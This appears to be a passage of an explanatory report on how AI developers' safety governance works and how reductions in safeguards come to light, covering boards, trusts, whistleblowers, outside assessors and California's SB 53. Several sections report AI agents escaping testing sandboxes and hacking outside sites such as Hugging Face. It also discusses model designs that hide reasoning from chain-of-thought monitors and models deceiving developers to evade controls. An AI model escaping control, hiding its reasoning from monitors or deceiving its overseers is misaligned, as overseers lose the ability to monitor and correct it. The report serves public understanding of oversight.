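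Altman denied that anyone had tried to "steal a charity" and argued that OpenAI could raise the money it needed only with a for-profit structure, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). OpenAI said Musk was trying to damage a competitor of xAI. Its lawyers got Campbell to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's.

On May 18, 2026, after less than two hours of discussion, nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). She said so much evidence supported the jury's finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot", according to Fortune (2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

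The jurors accepted the defence that Musk had sued too late. They did not find that OpenAI had kept to its mission, although news reports sometimes treat the result that way. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains that, because they accepted this defence, they did not have to decide whether Microsoft had aided a breach of charitable trust, or whether Musk had behaved too badly himself to deserve a remedy. Bloomberg Law described the core claims as "untested".

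The case also made public some of what OpenAI's directors were told before the crisis. In an email of October 1, 2022, which Willison quotes, Altman told them he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, and to do it soon, "before Stability or someone else does" (Stability AI is a British company). He thought the release would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it harder for new competitors to find funding. The first reason could pass as a safety argument, but the second is purely commercial. GPT-3 was already two years old, so the risk was probably small. The email is most interesting because it shows a chief executive giving his board a competitive reason for an irreversible release, since nobody can recall a model that people have copied.

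### Anthropic's trust

When Anthropic described its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, the trust had five members with no financial stake in the company. The members choose their own successors and gain the right over time to elect a majority of Anthropic's directors. The directors chosen by the trust include Jay Kreps, a software entrepreneur, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a cofounder of Netflix, in 2025.

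The trust works mainly through these appointments. Stelling and colleagues found that Anthropic's 2025 framework also entitled it to see deployment decisions and the safety reports behind them before a launch. The framework did not let the trustees block the launch. Trustees who objected could complain to the directors and, in time, choose different ones. That may be enough to influence a long argument about strategy, but it is too slow for a dispute over a model due for release within days.

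A sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders can also change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, under a "failsafe" included in Anthropic's 2023 description. The trust is meant partly to constrain shareholders, so the failsafe lets them remove a constraint on themselves if enough of them agree. Anthropic justified the failsafe by calling the structure experimental. This has some merit, because five unaccountable people could make a terrible mistake with a company this important.

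Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 made this a practical concern. The founders' joint share now gives them a narrow majority of the votes on general matters. If the failsafe survived the listing unchanged and the founders' share counts towards it, they could not reach a supermajority alone, but nobody else could reach one without them. The trust would then be safe from outside investors as long as the founders supported it. It would be much less secure if the founders and the large investors sided against the trustees.

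Anthropic's rewrite of its safety framework in February 2026 should have been a good test of the trust, but the trustees' advice about dropping the promise to pause does not appear to be public. Under the previous version, the company had to consult the trust about changes but did not need its agreement. The trustees may well have agreed with the change, since a trustee who cares about safety could accept Anthropic's argument that pausing alone would achieve little. Some of Anthropic's risk reports now need approval from a separate oversight body, which is presumably the trust.

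### Companies with a controlling owner

xAI once had a weak formal constraint and gave it up. Musk founded it in 2023 as a public benefit corporation in Nevada, and it had dropped that status by May 2024, the year he sued OpenAI for abandoning its charitable goals. The practical loss was probably small. Generally only shareholders and directors can sue to enforce a benefit corporation's purpose, and xAI's shareholders had invested in a company that Musk ran as he liked.

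Two mergers then moved xAI further from outside control. It bought X in March 2025, and SpaceX, where Musk had for years held a large majority of the votes, bought xAI in February 2026. An investor who worries about Grok now owns shares in a company that also launches rockets and sells satellite internet, so Grok is only one of many reasons to buy or sell. SpaceX has a board of directors, but any director who opposed Musk on a safeguard would still depend on his votes to stay on the board.

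Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through its two classes of shares. The public buys shares with one vote each, while he owns almost all the shares with ten. An owner with 13 of every 100 shares, all with ten votes, would have 130 votes to everyone else's 87, or about 60% of the total. Zuckerberg's real position is close to this. Other shareholders have repeatedly proposed giving every share one vote, and he has been able to defeat them each time.

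Meta's board could have discussed the decision to reject parental controls for the company's chatbots. In theory, it could even have dismissed Zuckerberg, but he could then have replaced the directors.

Founders argue that such arrangements protect a company from investors who care only about the next quarter. This could help safety, because an owner who can't be dismissed can delay a model for a year despite complaints. But concentrated control also makes safeguards depend on one person's judgement. Events at xAI and Meta suggest that this has weakened safeguards so far, though the record consists mostly of cases that became scandals, and a careful decision by an owner would rarely have made the news.

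Google and Microsoft fall in between. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a little over half the votes in its parent company, Alphabet, but neither is its chief executive. Commercial pressure doesn't require a dominant owner. Microsoft has no controlling shareholder, but it reportedly tested GPT-4 in India without approval.

### Grades for governance

Stelling and colleagues graded the governance described in 12 developers' safety frameworks and found a median score of 20%. A framework that combined the companies' best provisions would score 75%, so the low scores do not come from impossible standards. The table shows six developers' overall scores and their scores for four safeguards.

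| Developer | Governance overall | Board committee on risk | Oversight body besides the board | Executive in charge of risk | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 25% | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 10% or less | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| xAI | 16% | 10% or less | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Meta | 15% | 10% or less | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 10% or less | 10% | 0% | 10% |

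Anthropic and OpenAI have different protections. Anthropic gets credit for its trust and its Responsible Scaling Officer, though Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether that officer makes the decisions or challenges them. Someone who approves a launch is badly placed to criticise it. OpenAI scores well for its board committee and gets 90% for its Safety Advisory Group, but nothing for internal audit. In a bank or an airline, internal auditors check whether staff followed procedures and report to the board. An auditor at OpenAI in 2022 might have noticed before Toner did that two of three approvals were missing.

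The grades measure written policies, so a company can earn full marks for a committee that never meets, or low marks despite having a stubborn chief scientist whom everyone obeys. OpenAI's framework gives its Safety Advisory Group a substantial role, but the group had to review GPT-4o in a hurry. Stelling and colleagues also graded frameworks from before Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, so Anthropic's 49% describes a policy that no longer applies. Very low scores are the most useful, because an employee who wants to stop a release has nowhere obvious to go if the framework doesn't identify who can stop it.

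### Who stopped the training in 2026

After the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026 and early signs that Astra might be critically dangerous in cyberattacks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It announced this on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. In late September it paused training and testing again and delayed GPT-6.1 Astra.

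These decisions are evidence that commercial pressure does not always win. OpenAI said its new security requirements had caused significant costs and delays, and estimated that the extra monitoring added 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Toner, who had voted to dismiss Altman, called the September delay "a good decision" in an interview in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026). She also doubted that the public could trust any of the leading developers to think about risk properly with "a competitor breathing down their neck".

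It is much less clear who made the decisions. According to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*, Altman presented the August pause as a step the company had taken, in line with its commitment to intervene when its models' abilities outpace its safety work. Public accounts do not establish whether the Safety and Security Committee ordered the pauses and the delay to GPT-6.1 Astra, approved them or heard about them afterwards. Anthropic also paused some training that summer, and it is equally unclear whether its board or trust was involved.

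If management acted alone, the pauses reflected the executives' judgement at the time, and they could resume training when that judgement changed. They also had reasons besides safety to be careful, since the Hugging Face attack had embarrassed the company and another attack could have brought lawsuits or new laws. A formal body could still have influenced the decision without giving an order, because executives who know that a committee can block a release may hold the model back themselves to avoid a confrontation. Outsiders could not tell from the announcement whether this had happened.

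In September, Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, though agreement could be hard to reach (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). At about the same time, OpenAI stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription because Astra was using so much computing power. A company short of chips gives up somewhat less by postponing a large training run, so it is hard to tell how much OpenAI's restraint hurt its business.

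One of OpenAI's new rules gives more people the power to stop an activity. When its monitoring system flags a likely breach of an important security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Nobody has to persuade the chief executive first, so this rule is harder to bend under launch pressure than a committee's general authority. But management wrote the rule and can presumably change it.

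California may be able to find out who decided, because its agreement with OpenAI provides for the attorney general's office to meet senior people at the company every quarter and members of the nonprofit's board twice a year. The agreement also requires the company to publish a report on its mission at least once a year. OpenAI could list in that report each time the Safety and Security Committee delayed a release or demanded changes, without disclosing anything useful to a competitor.

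## How former staff, reporters and courts uncover the changes

Almost everything the public knows about the safety board OpenAI shared with Microsoft came from former OpenAI staff or from testimony in Musk's lawsuit. Neither company had much reason to publish this information. Other cases became public in different ways, and how a case becomes public affects how much of it outsiders can check.

| Change or decision | How it first became public | Company's response |
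|---|---|---|
| xAI tells Grok to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump | Users read the system prompt | Confirmed it and reversed it |
| xAI drops its rule against labelling sexual material | Former employees talked to a newspaper | Did not answer |
| OpenAI tests GPT-4o in one week | Insiders talked to a newspaper | Confirmed the week and defended it |
| Meta's standards allow romantic talk with children | Reuters obtained the document | Confirmed it and deleted the passages |
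| Meta managers refuse parental controls for chatbots | New Mexico obtained internal messages | Accused the state of cherry-picking |
| xAI replaces its promise of outside red-teaming | A researcher compared two versions of the policy | Published no explanation |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause | Anthropic announced it | Defended it at length |

### Interviews with former employees

Reporters often start with people who have left, because they have less to lose than current staff. Former employees can describe things that nobody wrote down, such as who pushed for a launch date in a meeting and who objected.

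A careful reporter interviews several sources separately, checks whether their details match, asks for an email or a calendar entry, and then puts the claims to the company. The number of sources matters less than whether each of them saw the event. Five people who heard the same story from one colleague amount to one source, and readers usually can't tell, because a newspaper that protects its sources can't explain what positions they held.

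Anonymous sources may also be biased. A dismissed engineer may want the company to look reckless, while one who still owns shares may want to protect their value. But people who approved of a decision seldom call a newspaper about it, so ignoring everyone with a complaint would mean ignoring most witnesses. A better test is how specific the claim is. "The tests took one week" was specific enough for OpenAI to confirm. The man who said "Safety is a dead org" may have been sincere, but his claim is too vague for xAI to confirm or disprove.

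Former employees can't describe what happened after they left, and many never saw the decisions that a few executives made in private. Current staff sometimes know more. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a letter from House Democrats that relies on an account in The New York Times. According to that account, months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings when it answered an earlier letter on August 31, so a congressional inquiry had missed something that at least two employees and several executives knew.

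### Leaked documents and source code

A document preserves the exact wording, which a former employee may misremember. Reporters can check whether it is genuine by asking the company, finding a second person who has seen it, or comparing it with how the product behaves. Reuters asked Meta about its chatbot standards, and Meta confirmed they were genuine. The Washington Post read the instructions for xAI's companion Ani in the code of Grok's website, so it didn't need a source to confirm them.

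A genuine document can still mislead. It may be a draft that managers rejected, or an excerpt from a longer text that softens it. A written rule also doesn't prove that the model followed it. OpenAI's Model Spec banned encouraging self-harm throughout the months when, according to the Raine family, ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with their son. Rulebooks also rarely record the reason for a change or who asked for it.

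### Lawsuits and subpoenas

A complaint by itself proves little, because anyone can make claims in one. But if the case reaches discovery, each side has to hand over relevant documents, and witnesses have to answer questions under oath. Witnesses who lie risk prosecution, so their testimony deserves more weight than the same remark from an anonymous source.

Most of the material never reaches the public. Courts commonly let companies mark documents as confidential, a settlement can end the case before trial, and the lawyers choose which messages to quote. The process is also slow. New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023, and the messages about its chatbots became public in January 2026. But the public can learn something even when the plaintiff loses. Musk lost because he sued too late, and his case still produced Altman's 2022 email to the board and Murati's testimony about a skipped safety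 review.

State attorneys general can also demand records before they sue. California Attorney General Rob Bonta began investigating the Hugging Face attack in September 2026, sent OpenAI a subpoena for records later that month and sued the company on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. But OpenAI did tell his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem and that the lawsuit singled it out for something every major lab had found, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

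Bonta also alleges that OpenAI "deliberately omits or removes" the protections used in its public models while it trains and experiments with new ones. Testers have to switch off some filters to find out what a model can do, so the case will probably depend more on whether OpenAI contained and monitored the unprotected models well enough than on the removal itself. If the case reaches discovery, internal messages could show whether anyone decided to cut back on containment or monitoring to save time.

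### Measuring a model from outside

Researchers can detect a reduction in safeguards without insiders' help by putting the same questions to a model before and after the change. The New York Times did this with Grok's political answers, and AI Forensics did something similar with Grok's images. Other researchers can repeat these tests, which they can't do with an anonymous interview.

Detecting a change by testing requires a measurement taken before anyone knew the change was coming. A small change also takes many requests to detect. Suppose a chatbot refuses 95% of a certain kind of harmful request before an edit and 90% after it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop by the usual statistical standard, a researcher would need to send roughly 430 requests each time. If the failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000, the researcher needs about 2,900 each time. A fairly diligent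 tester can therefore miss a fivefold rise in failures, and a developer may block the account of anyone who sends thousands of requests about weapons.

Even a clear change in a model's scores doesn't show what caused it. When Grok's scores on an ethnonationalist claim changed in November 2025, xAI might have edited the prompt or simply moved users to a cheaper model.

Outsiders can also learn what AI agents have done from the traces they leave on other people's computers. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that companies often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. In one such case, the researchers who traced the hijacking of a German website suggested that OpenAI had known by June and had cut off its agents' access. In a letter published by his office (2026), Senator Blumenthal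 asked the company why it hadn't disclosed this. Traces can reveal an agent's actions, but companies decide internally how closely to monitor their agents.

### Comparing archived web pages

Developers publish their safety frameworks and usage policies online, so a program can save each page regularly, compare it with the last copy and flag any difference. A person then decides whether the edit matters. The Midas Project, a small American nonprofit that campaigns on the conduct of AI companies, runs such a tracker, AI Policy Watchtower. The Internet Archive keeps old copies of many of the same pages, which readers can use to check the tracker's findings.

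In March 2025 The Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had removed from its website a set of voluntary commitments it had made to the Biden administration in 2023. Anthropic said it still stood by them. The deletion alone didn't show whether the company had changed its behaviour, its intentions or only its website. Trackers can reliably establish that wording changed and when, but they can rarely show who wanted it changed. They also can't detect changes to unpublished system prompts, filters or testing schedules.

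The Midas Project criticizes the companies it tracks, so it has a motive to read their edits unkindly, but anyone can compare the old and new texts. In 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed the group as part of its legal fight with Musk and asked about its funding. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind some of its critics, while the group's founder, Tyler Johnston, saw the subpoena as an attempt at intimidation.

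### Incident databases

Incident databases collect cases in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. At the AI Incident Database, one of the best known, editors group news reports about the same event under one entry that lists the date and the alleged developer, deployer and victims. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically scans the news for incidents.

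Incident databases can show that a kind of harm keeps happening, or that one product appears often. But each entry starts with a harm, and editors can't record a cause that nobody has reported. An entry on Grok's undressed images can list the victims and the week it happened, but the decision to let staff label AI-made nudes came months earlier, and the public learned of it only through a newspaper investigation. Editors also can't count harms that no journalist covered, so a fall in entries may mean that products are safer or that reporters have lost interest.

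### OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements

Several of these channels depend on employees who are willing to talk. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and its paperwork allowed it to cancel the vested equity of anyone who refused. Vested equity is a stake in the company that an employee has already earned as pay, and for some of OpenAI's staff it was worth millions of dollars. The agreement also barred people from revealing that it existed, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a former employee who stayed silent had no complaints or had signed.

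Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who later described the Bing test in India, chose to give up his equity so that he could criticise OpenAI. He valued it at about $1.7 million, most of what he and his family owned.

Vox revealed the terms in May 2024. Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the clause on vested equity, and that OpenAI had never used it. Vox then published company documents that contained such provisions and that he had signed. He may not have read them closely, but he was still responsible for them. Within days OpenAI dropped the clause and told former employees that it would not enforce the agreements.

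The affair is a reason to be careful with the record before 2024. If few former OpenAI employees criticised its safeguards in, say, 2022, the agreements may partly explain why.

### The 2024 letter and what changed

On June 4, 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* carries the text. The signatories wanted companies to make four promises:

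- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks;
- to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- to let staff criticise the company's technology in public, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to punish staff who disclose confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The last request was the boldest, since no company likes to let its employees decide when to disclose its secrets. But if a company refuses it, an employee who knows that managers cut a test short can complain only to people who may have approved that decision.

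OpenAI answered that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that debate was crucial and pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). In July, after a whistleblower disclosure, five senators asked the company for more information, as Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* (2024) reports. In their letter, published by Senator Schatz's office, they asked whether OpenAI itself protected whistleblowers from retaliation, as it required its suppliers to do.

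OpenAI later published its full policy on raising concerns. In mid-2025 the Future of Life Institute found that no other company in its index had done so. This was real progress for a company that had recently kept its exit terms secret. But OpenAI gave up only the power to stop criticism. Like other developers, it could still dismiss staff for mishandling confidential information, as it had already done to a critic.

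In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov of its superalignment team over alleged leaks. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that it was unclear what they were supposed to have leaked. Aschenbrenner says HR gave him an official warning over a memo he had sent the board about weak protection against espionage. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, he also says that interviewers asked him before his dismissal about his views on safety and his team's loyalty to the company. OpenAI said that his security concerns had not led to his dismissal.

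### Kim v. xAI and SpaceX

Devin Kim's June 2026 lawsuit against xAI and SpaceX raises the same issue at a company with far fewer safety staff. He says xAI fired him over his warnings about Grok before he could present them to its leaders.

The companies had not commented when the suit became public. No court appears to have ruled on his claims by late November, so both the warnings and the motive are still allegations.

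Kim's warnings should be easier to prove than the motive for his dismissal. If he prepared slides or sent messages about Grok's dangers, they will have dates, and they could show what xAI's managers knew even if he loses the case. A company can nearly always give another reason for dismissing an engineer, and that reason may be true, so his lawyers will want to know who made the decision, when, and whether they knew about the presentation. If his contract requires private arbitration, the companies could try to move the dispute out of open court, and the public might learn very little.

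### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1, 2026, that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). Most of what follows comes from the newspaper's longer account later that month, *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

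All three had worked on a 2025 paper about chain of thought, the notes in which a model works through a problem before it answers. If a model writes there that it plans to break into a server, staff or a monitoring program can catch it. Some newer designs let a model do more of this reasoning without writing it down. A company that adopts such a design weakens a safeguard without changing a filter or a rule. Balesni and others at OpenAI argued in August that developers should agree not to adopt such designs. Balesni discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior executive. He says that OpenAI also gave him permission to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

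On September 1 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused", but the company began looking for the leaker. Its investigators suspected Greenblatt was the go-between. They called in the three researchers, among others, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set their Signal chats with him to delete messages automatically. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to separate 2 p.m. meetings and dismissed them. Greenblatt denies passing confidential information to The Information.

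The reasons they say they heard were not the same.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | He was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's Hugging Face investigation, so talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to mean that he had leaked secrets | He never shared OpenAI's confidential information |
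| Wang | She repeatedly opened an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier; she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it |

On October 8 they published a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, urging the company to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, let its researchers keep talking to outsiders, and keep its promise to bring in outside assessors. They also asked for clear rules on contact with outsiders "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are", as quoted by thezvi. Balesni wrote separately that OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

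OpenAI replied the next day that all three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what they described, and that it does not dismiss anyone for raising concerns. It also endorsed much of what they had asked for, according to the statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for dismissal. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox itself, which leaves it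 unclear what Wang did wrong.

### What neither side has shown

OpenAI has not publicly identified any information that any of the three mishandled, or who received it. It hasn't claimed to have proof that one of them was The Information's source. The researchers say they never got a written explanation. A company can have decent reasons to keep quiet, including employees' privacy and the risk of a lawsuit, and a detailed account might reveal the secrets it wants to protect. But without more detail, "a breach of trust" could mean anything from passing model designs to a competitor to using the wrong app.

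The researchers have not shown that OpenAI dismissed them because of their views. There is reason to suspect it, since they had pressed for unwelcome restrictions and Korbak had argued that METR was getting too little access. But OpenAI had tolerated this for months, had chosen Korbak to work with METR, and had a real leak to investigate. Neither side can now use the deleted messages to settle whether the researchers leaked anything. Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice", which is true against hackers, but they leave no record for someone who may later have to account for what he told an outsider.

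OpenAI's explanation about information rules would look weak if it only warned other employees who used Signal with outsiders or opened a sensitive email by mistake. The researchers' case would be much weaker if OpenAI dismissed those employees too. Only OpenAI has the records of how it treated them, but a court could order it to produce them.

The effect on remaining staff may be much the same whichever side is right. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise concerns. His account is second-hand and he has an interest in the matter, but it is easy to believe, because employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it.

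Twenty House Democrats asked Altman on October 29 to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked what the three had shared and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and set a November 13 deadline. OpenAI does not appear to have published its answers.

### Assessors inside the company

OpenAI did go ahead with outside assessors, announcing agreements on November 16 with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study the safety or inner workings of AI models. In principle they could spot a reduction in safeguards that no user would notice, since OpenAI says they may see source code, training data and monitoring systems if an assessment needs them.

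The terms are narrower than the employee-level access Altman promised in September. Transluce has access only to the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approves in advance, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Apollo's six assessors will spend four months inside the company. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts them, the assessors must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to an NPR report reposted by Head Topics as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects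 to deepen the arrangement.

Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may disclose that it declined, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unflattering, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. These protections stop the company from silently burying a bad result, but they offer little to an engineer who wants to report privately that a manager shortened a test. The engineer may have to get onto a list first, and then hope that OpenAI confirms the story or that Apollo can verify it from the files.

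Anthropic took a somewhat different approach with METR by telling its employees that they should share information with METR's staff, except for listed categories such as model architectures. Balesni and Korbak were worried about changes to architectures, so METR could miss a change of that kind. Still, Anthropic's employees at least know what they may share.

### Reductions that nobody would notice

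The known cases come disproportionately from companies with public products, many departing employees or big lawsuits. xAI has had all of these, and Grok's mistakes appear in public posts that millions of people can see. Suppose two developers each weaken 20 safeguards in a year. One has a popular chatbot and dozens of unhappy former employees, and ten of its changes become public. Only one of the other developer's changes does. The first developer then appears to have weakened ten times as many safeguards, although both weakened the same number.

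Google and Microsoft appear less often in this record than xAI and OpenAI. Google and Microsoft may have been more careful, or their former staff may have talked less. Anthropic appears partly because it publishes long explanations that critics can examine for flaws, and a company that published less would have looked better.

Most of the other ways these changes come to light start with visible harm. An injured person complains, a reporter calls former employees, a lawyer files a suit, and a court may then force the company to hand over its messages. Suppose instead that a developer loosens the filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses, letting ten more bad requests through each month, but none of the senders manages to make anything. They won't complain about getting an answer, no one has an injury to sue over, and the incident databases have nothing to record. A researcher outside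 the company would need to ask thousands of forbidden questions to detect the difference.

The few engineers who know about the edit to the filter may think it was sensible. One who disagrees would have to risk their career to expose a change that hasn't hurt anyone, and would struggle to interest a newspaper in it. The first outside sign might be an attack, and investigators would need both the attacker's conversations and the history of the filter to connect the attack to the edit.

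## What developers must disclose about a lowered safeguard

The laws in force in late 2026 mostly require disclosure when a company rewrites a published policy, releases a model or learns of serious harm. Many reductions in safeguards involve none of these. Even under California's law, the best-known American law on frontier AI, a developer that loosens its filter for questions about dangerous viruses may not have to tell anyone, provided the change doesn't contradict the safety framework on its website.

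### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) took effect on January 1, 2026, and applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Most of its duties fall on large developers, which it defines as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Companies must include the revenue of affiliates under the same control, so xAI can't avoid those duties by counting only Grok's revenue.

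A large developer must publish a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including danger thresholds, outside assessments, the security of model weights and the risks of using models internally. The company must comply with whatever it publishes, but the law doesn't specify what standards it must adopt (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

The company has 30 days after a "material modification" to its framework to publish the new text and a justification. The law doesn't define "material modification". The 30 days seem to run from the change, so a company could loosen a rule, release a model a week later and give its reasons three weeks after that.

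In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and explained why at length, so it seems to have met this duty. xAI's compliance is more doubtful for its June 2026 revision, because Zhu found no published account of it. Unless xAI gave its reasons elsewhere, it appears to have missed the deadline. No regulator has publicly accused it of that, and xAI could argue that the changes were not legally material.

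A developer must also publish a report when it releases a new or "substantially modified" frontier model. The report lists the model's intended uses and any "generally applicable" restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. Loosening a filter probably doesn't count as modifying the model, because the filter is a separate program. A concession to a single customer, such as the one Anthropic made to the Defense Department in 2025, probably doesn't change a generally applicable restriction either.

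SB 53 requires a developer to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk.

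A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control.

Large developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they follow their frameworks, though the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that barely qualifies as large.

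The state may also struggle to discover violations. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An earlier bill by the law's author, state senator Scott Wiener, originally provided for outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that Wiener has predicted audits could return under the next governor.

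### Employees who report a reduction

SB 53 forbids developers from silencing or punishing "covered" employees who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. These employees may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, their own managers or a colleague with the power to investigate. The law doesn't mention journalists or outside safety groups, so it would offer little help to an employee whose employer objected to contact with them.

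Covered employees are only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who overhears that managers cut a test short may not be covered. California's general whistleblower law still protects other staff who report suspected lawbreaking, but shortening a test is often legal.

Covered employees have fairly strong protection. Large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on their complaint. They must also show the complaints and responses to their officers and directors at least every quarter, except for anyone the complaint accuses. This could help a board that otherwise hears about safety only from the chief executive.

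The law also makes it harder to fire a critic on a pretext. If the employee shows that a protected report contributed to the firing, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired the person anyway. Devin Kim says xAI fired him in September 2025, more than three months before this rule took effect.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would protect people who report AI security weaknesses or a company's failure to respond to serious dangers, and it would stop employers from using arbitration agreements to waive those rights. It does not appear to have become law as of late November 2026.

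### Why the Hugging Face attack fell outside the law

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had lost control of its models, but under SB 53 a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury.

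The exclusion for safety tests in California's AI law applies only to the category about deception, and only to tests designed to provoke it. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, so KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* goes too far in saying that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

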